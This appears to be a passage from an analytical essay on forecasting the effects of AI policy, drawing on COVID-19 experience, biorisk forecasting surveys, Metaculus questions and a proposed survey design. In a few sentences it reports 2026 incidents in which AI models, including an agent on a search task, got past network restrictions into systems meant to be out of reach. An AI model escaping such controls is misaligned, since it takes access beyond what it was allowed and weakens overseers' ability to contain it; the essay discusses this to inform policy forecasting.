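Growth is slower than in an epidemic, at least in the flaw counts. Google's monthly total rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, doubling about every six and a half months. In March 2020, infections could grow 128-fold in the three weeks before a measure's effects showed up in the death counts. A series growing like the flaw counts would rise by about 8% in that time. For AI measures with gradual effects, reporting delays should harm forecasts much less than they did in 2020.

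Conditions can still change suddenly. Before June, Microsoft published about 100 flaws a month, by Talos's count. It published 975 in September, three of which attackers had already exploited, and 1,415 in October, one of which had been exploited. A May forecast of how long companies would take to patch under a new rule would have been based on about a tenth of September's workload. New variants similarly made the pandemic's scenario projections less accurate, but modellers could keep their theory of transmission and put in a new value of R. It is less clear which parts of an AI forecast would still hold after a new generation of models.

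### Four states and a handful of firms

The effect of an AI measure is hard to detect statistically because there are few places or companies to compare. Dave and colleagues could check whether Texas stood out among 24 states after its reopening, but Waymo's freeway service covered only four. Even without the nationwide pause, the strongest result California could have had on the same test was the largest gap of the four, which happens by chance 25% of the time. The test needs at least 20 comparable places or companies to reach the usual 5% threshold, and only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models.

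Those few companies also plan ahead and try to influence the rules, whereas people who stayed at home in March 2020 weren't doing it to shape the next order. On 28 September, while its models were paused, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement-learning run before they continue it. OpenAI's policy proposals also call for leading labs to act together, and for governments to change the labs' incentives, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities.

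A forecast of what would happen if a government required safety cases has to allow for what companies would do without the rule. OpenAI was already working on a framework, so the rule might change little there, just as a higher occupancy limit changed little for half-empty restaurants in Texas. Most of the effect would come from companies with no such plans. OpenAI's support for the rule could reflect real concern about safety, a wish to see competitors slowed equally, or an attempt to get a mild law instead of a strict one. In August, members of Congress were already promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill in response to the summer's incidents. The same incidents were also pushing companies towards restraint, so any comparison of behaviour before and after a new law would mix the effect of the law with the effect of the incidents.

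The decisions of a few AI firms don't average out as those of millions of people do. Suppose a measure works only if all five leading firms comply, and each has an 80% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all five comply is 0.8^5, or 33%. If they all follow the same leader, the chance is 80%. If each waits for the others to go first, it may be close to zero. A survey could find an average expected compliance of 80% in all three cases.

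### Writers on COVID-19 and AI

*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* draws on the pandemic to argue that even if AI became powerful gradually, institutions would probably not learn enough from the weaker systems that came first. The lessons governments learned from SARS did not carry over to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. General AI might likewise differ from earlier systems in ways that make the methods developed for them fail. Supporters of the comparison add later examples, such as Britain's delay in locking down against the Alpha variant. Ministers were reluctant to cancel Christmas, although the harm of acting late was well known by then.

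Critics reply that the pandemic kept producing new problems, such as broken supply chains, while the problems of aligning AI may stay much the same as systems improve. If they are right, evidence about AI measures would stay useful for longer than evidence from spring 2020 did. The incidents of 2026 give this view some support, because in the Hugging Face case, Meta's case and OpenAI's September escape, a model got into systems or networks that were supposed to be out of its reach.

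Another objection is that COVID-19 had cheap and effective countermeasures, such as good masks, and that a virus can't plan ways around them. The virus's inability to plan is the most serious difference for forecasting. A mask that blocks a virus today will block the same virus next month, and variants take time to evolve. In September, an AI agent found a gap in its network restrictions during an ordinary search task. Estimates based on weaker models could greatly overstate how well such restrictions will hold against the next model.

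Many people, including policymakers, misjudged exponential growth well into the pandemic. Supporters of the analogy can fairly cite this against the claim that people find a pandemic easier to understand than AI risk.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* treats American pandemic preparedness as a model for spotting AI threats early and responding quickly. Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that in general, framing an incident as a crisis makes a wider range of measures seem legitimate and concentrates authority for a while, but lasting change depends on existing legal and institutional routes. This is also how confounding by indication arises, because the same incident reveals a danger and makes a measure politically possible.

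Most of these writers ask whether governments will act in time, which is a separate question from whether anyone can predict what their actions will do. India acted quickly, locking down in March 2020 with only a few hundred recorded cases, but this speed did not make the lockdown's effect easier to forecast.

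## Asking and scoring forecasts of an AI policy's effects

Several groups have published forecasts involving AI policy. Some of these forecasts give the chance that a government will adopt a rule, and others predict an outcome assuming that it does or doesn't. An official deciding whether to adopt the rule needs to know how much difference it would make, but forecasters have rarely been asked to estimate that.

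### Biological risk with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get accurate forecasts, came close in a survey about whether language models could help someone cause an epidemic. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They then asked how the chance would change in 13 scenarios for what AI could do, and in some of these with safeguards added. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' medians:

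| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protections against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The last two rows come closest to forecasting a policy's effect, because AI has the same abilities in both. They imply that the safeguards would cut the risk by about two thirds.

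Some confounding may remain, because a government might require screening only after a near miss, and an expert who pictured that would raise her forecast of the risk with safeguards. Comparing the median forecasts with and without safeguards can also mislead. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.1%, 1.25% and 5% without safeguards and, in the same order, at 0.1%, 1.2% and 0.4% with them. The median forecast falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, but the median reduction that the experts expect is only 0.05 percentage points. Researchers should therefore calculate each expert's difference before taking the median.

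The outcome in 2028 will hardly help to score these forecasts, because even at a probability of 1.25%, there would be a 98.75% chance of no such epidemic.

### The capability arrived early

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, before the study came out. Based on the experts' own answers, the forecast for 2028 should then have risen to about 1.5%.

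A later survey suggests that it didn't. Some time after August 2025, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists nearly the same question about 2028, and the median was again 0.3% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The samples differed, so the comparison is rough. Perhaps people overestimate how much a test result would change their minds. Or perhaps the earlier experts assumed that a model able to match virologists would also be far more capable than o3 in other ways.

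Other evidence since then is mixed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with little training in biology can perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks when they use language models. But a randomised trial found no benefit from the models in laboratory work.

Active Site, a nonprofit, ran that trial in mid-2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless type of virus. A random half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

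| Median forecast of | Internet only | With language models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| *Result* | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

Because access to the models was assigned at random, the forecasts of both success rates could be scored, as could the difference between them. Forecasters ranked differently on the two scores. Virologists were furthest off on both success rates, but the difference implied by their forecasts was closer to the result than the whole sample's.

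The trial was small, and the percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −9 to +6 points. This excludes the 15-point gain that the median forecaster expected but includes a gain of 5 points, which would have raised the novices' success rate by three quarters.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked for forecasts given the results of a future trial, and the median forecast was 0.7% if 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without. Forecasters expected 7% to succeed with the models if someone repeated the trial in 2026. That could easily be too low, given how inaccurate the forecasts for the virology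 test were.

### Timelines that assume no slowdown

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will reach certain abilities, instead leaves out the effects of policy. Until this summer, its members had not agreed on whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. In August, they decided to forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

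In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They consider such a researcher to have arrived roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

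The change was mainly due to an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Their most aggressive earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

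These are forecasts of an outcome given that nobody adopts a policy, which can mean either that nobody can intervene or that nobody happens to. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast, with a superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 unless someone intervenes, or slow, with one arriving later. Companies or governments intervene in 60% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones. If nobody could intervene, the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 would be 50%. Among the cases in which nobody happens to intervene, it is 0.20 ÷ 0.65 = 31%, because the lack of an intervention is evidence that progress is slow. The August wording refers to the 50%, but the November wording could refer to either number.

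Lifland and colleagues also call for an industry-wide pause. If companies follow that advice, nobody will be able to score the forecast. In August, the same group had described how the United States might do this in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed.

Forecasting the effect of a slowdown requires a second set of dates, which the group's model can now produce because it simulates the leading company's training runs and can cut the computing power available. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes a similar calculation, combining a model of progress with OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030 to estimate how long a slowdown in computing power would delay AI's ability to complete longer tasks. Like the pandemic's scenario projections, these results aren't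 confounded by indication, but they depend on the assumed link between computing power and progress.

### Metaculus on limits to computing power

Metaculus has a pair of questions about whether the United States will restrict computing capacity before 2050. In 2023, according to a footnote in *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*, forecasters gave a 37% chance if human-level AI arrives by 2040 and 22% if it doesn't. By July 2025, 52 forecasters on Metaculus put the chances at 30% and 15%.

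The gap was 15 points both times. It reflects how forecasters expect policy to depend on AI capability, not what they expect a restriction to achieve. They apparently think governments will respond to powerful AI, as they did to rising COVID-19 cases. The gap may understate that response, because a restriction in the 2030s might delay human-level AI past 2040, which would raise the chance of a restriction in the "if not" condition.

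The pair's forecasts are also inconsistent with the forecast for the question that the pair splits in two. The overall chance of a restriction has to lie between the two conditional chances, but the forecast for Metaculus' *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?* (2022) was 41.9% in December 2024 and 39.9% in June 2026, both above 30%. Fewer people answered the pair, and they have little reason to keep the "if not" figure accurate. In November 2025, Metaculus' *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (2016) gave a 96% chance that human-level AI will arrive in time, so there is only about a 4% chance that the "if not" forecasts will ever count.

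In another pair of Metaculus questions, twelve forecasters did predict an outcome given a policy. They estimated when AI would be capable of developing AI software. Their median was July 2028 if the United States restricted computing power before 2026, and April 2027 if it didn't. The United States did not restrict it, so Metaculus annulled the July 2028 forecast. The 15-month gap might underestimate the delay that the restriction itself would cause, because a government that restricted computing power so early would probably have seen something alarming, which would suggest faster progress.

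### Forecasts of the rules themselves

Most forecasting questions about AI rules are only about whether a government will adopt them. These forecasts help a company plan for a rule, but they don't help a legislator choose one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports one such forecast from its regular panel of AI experts, and Metaculus has several. All date from May or June 2026.

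| Event | Chance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK or EU restricts the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028 | 25% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| The same, by 2030 | 50% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 | 9% | Metaculus |
| US government controls an AI company or project before 2029 | 23% | Metaculus |

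Whether an event counts depends heavily on the question's wording. On 12 June, two days after the expert survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Georgia's partial reopening had caused the same kind of difficulty.

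Experts who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. Those who expected a later one argued that companies' own restraint makes government action less necessary. Forecasting a government restriction therefore depends partly on forecasting what companies will do without one.

Small differences in wording also change forecasts. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* listed a 16% chance that the United States and China would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI by 2030, and a 26% chance that they would have signed one. Countries can sign treaties and never ratify them, which may explain some of the gap. In December 2025, Manifold gave a 1.5% chance that the United States would limit computing power before 2026, and noted that concerns about cryptocurrency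 or the environment could also lead to such a limit.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts to forecast a much larger policy intervention, again conditional on AI capability. They gave an average chance of 34% that a government-led project would be the first to build AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming someone in the United States does so by 2035. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%.

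Other surveys condition their forecasts on AI capabilities and leave policy out. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow from hypothetical test results. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts predicted that if AI progresses rapidly, 55% of American adults will be in the labour force by 2050, down from 62%. They attributed about half of the fall to AI. Asking how much of a change AI would cause is a good model for policy questions, because the answer is a direct estimate of an effect.

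### A design for the question

Suppose Congress is considering a law that would require AI developers to report serious incidents, and an agency wants forecasts of its effect. A survey could go as follows.

1. State what will trigger the decision and when it will come. If the Senate votes on 1 June and the survey closes on 31 May, forecasters know most of what senators know. If the vote moves to September, the organisers have to run the survey again. When the trigger is a capability, someone should also check that AI doesn't already have it.

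2. Ask separately for the chance that the law passes. Organisers can use this to catch contradictions like the one on Metaculus. It takes only one more question, although publishing the answer might influence the vote.

3. Ask for the outcome with and without the law in the same circumstances. Organisers should name whatever might influence both the vote and the outcome, such as a serious incident in May. Forecasters then give four numbers: with and without the law, after a quiet May and after a bad one. The effect is the average of the two differences, weighted by how likely each kind of May is. Every further circumstance doubles the work, so three circumstances require 16 forecasts, or 80 minutes at five minutes each.

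4. Define partial adoption beforehand. Congress might cover only the largest developers, or pass the law and delay its start. The organisers can list these versions and say which count as the law. If they treat each version as a separate condition, they need more forecasts, and each has less chance of being scored.

5. Ask what companies would do without the law. If three of the five largest developers would report their incidents anyway, the law can change the behaviour of only two. Outsiders often can't see companies' plans, and a company that opposes the law has a reason to promise more than it will do.

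6. Choose an outcome that the law doesn't redefine. A count of reported incidents fails this test, because the law changes what companies report. Independent audits are better but expensive. Deaths are harder to hide, but they may be too rare to show any effect.

7. Score the forecasts for whichever condition occurs, with a proper scoring rule, and decide before the vote how to estimate the other outcome. Companies that the law exempts might serve as a comparison. Where there is none, organisers can fall back on Karger and colleagues' method of scoring people against a second skilled panel, which is cheap but a weaker check.

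Few organisers will want to carry out all seven steps for every question. Defining partial adoption and choosing a sound outcome take little more than careful drafting, and a mistake in either can make the whole survey useless. The full set of conditional forecasts is worth the effort mainly when the decision is important and has not yet been made.

### When the law changes the count

Suppose developers have 100 serious incidents a year and report 30% of them. The reporting law makes them more careful, so true incidents fall to 75, and it raises the share reported to 60%.

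| | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 75 |
| Share reported | 30% | 60% |
| Reported incidents | 30 | 45 |

A perfect forecaster asked about reported incidents would answer 30 without the law and 45 with it. Both answers are right, and the law does cause 15 more reports. But a senator who read this as 15 more incidents would vote against a law that prevents 25. Randomising who gets the law wouldn't help, because the problem is the choice of outcome. Because the law doubles the share of incidents that are reported, the number of reports would fall only if the law cut true incidents by more than half.

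One remedy is to have independent auditors examine a random fifth of all developers' activity each year, with or without the law. They would find about 20 incidents without it and 15 with it, for estimated totals of 100 and 75. But the difference between 20 and 15 could easily be due to chance. The auditors would need to examine much more activity or also count less serious incidents, which are more common but may respond to the law differently.

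The Forecasting Research Institute's panel faced this problem with cybercrime. Its experts predicted that losses reported to the FBI in 2031 would be $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. If a new law made companies report fraud, reported losses could rise towards the higher figure even if fraud did not increase. The biological-risk survey avoided this problem by asking about epidemics with over 100,000 deaths, which would be noticed under any reporting rule, but such epidemics are too rare for the forecasts to be scored.

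### Introducing rules in stages

If a rule starts in different places at different times, the places where it hasn't started can serve as a comparison. American states already offer some of these comparisons. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported in December that states were still ahead of Congress on AI rules. But a federal law may override the states' rules. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would do so for three years, removing much of the variation between states.

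Less evidence would be lost than this suggests, because a developer that changes a model to satisfy one state may release the same version everywhere, leaving little difference between states to compare. Waymo, for example, stopped its freeway rides nationwide after California's ban. State comparisons work better for rules on local users of AI, such as schools, hospitals and employers.

Congress could phase in the reporting duty for developers by lottery. If the duty covered six companies and a lottery chose three to start a year early, there would be 20 ways to choose the three. The clearest possible result, with all three early starters doing better than all three others, would happen by chance 5% of the time. That just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance, and if one company dropped out, even the clearest result would miss it. The companies due to start later might also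 prepare in advance, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

There are far more AI users than AI developers, so a company could test a safeguard on a random half of its accounts. But a determined attacker could open another account, and misuse would then fall among the protected accounts while total misuse stayed the same. Leaving half the accounts without a safeguard against epidemics would also be indefensible. Testers could instead send DNA companies harmless orders that look suspicious, at random times before and after a screening law takes effect, and count how many are filled.

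### AI systems as conditional forecasters

An AI system could answer 16 versions of a question in minutes, which would remove most of the work of asking for both outcomes in several circumstances. It is unclear whether it would answer them well, because the main comparisons between AI systems and people have used ordinary questions about what will happen.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) concluded that people still forecast much better than LLMs, comparing a Brier score of 0.135 for o3 with 0.0225 for expert forecasters hired by Metaculus. But its table gives 0.0225 as the experts' median score and 0.157 as their mean, over 157 questions. If o3's 0.135 is a mean, the model scored slightly better than the experts. In Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), political scientists compared forecasts from three AI systems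 with those of experts and Metaculus, again for events such as political decisions rather than the effects of policies.

A good record on ordinary questions wouldn't show that an AI system can forecast a policy's effects. Training it on conditional questions that have resolved might make it worse at this, since it would be rewarded for treating a lockdown as a sign of a severe outbreak. Randomised trials would be a better test, because they show what happens both with and without the intervention. AI systems could have predicted, as Parry and colleagues' 77 forecasters did, how many novices would succeed with and without language models. Organisers would need to collect the forecasts before anyone published the results, since a model trained later might repeat the results from its training data.
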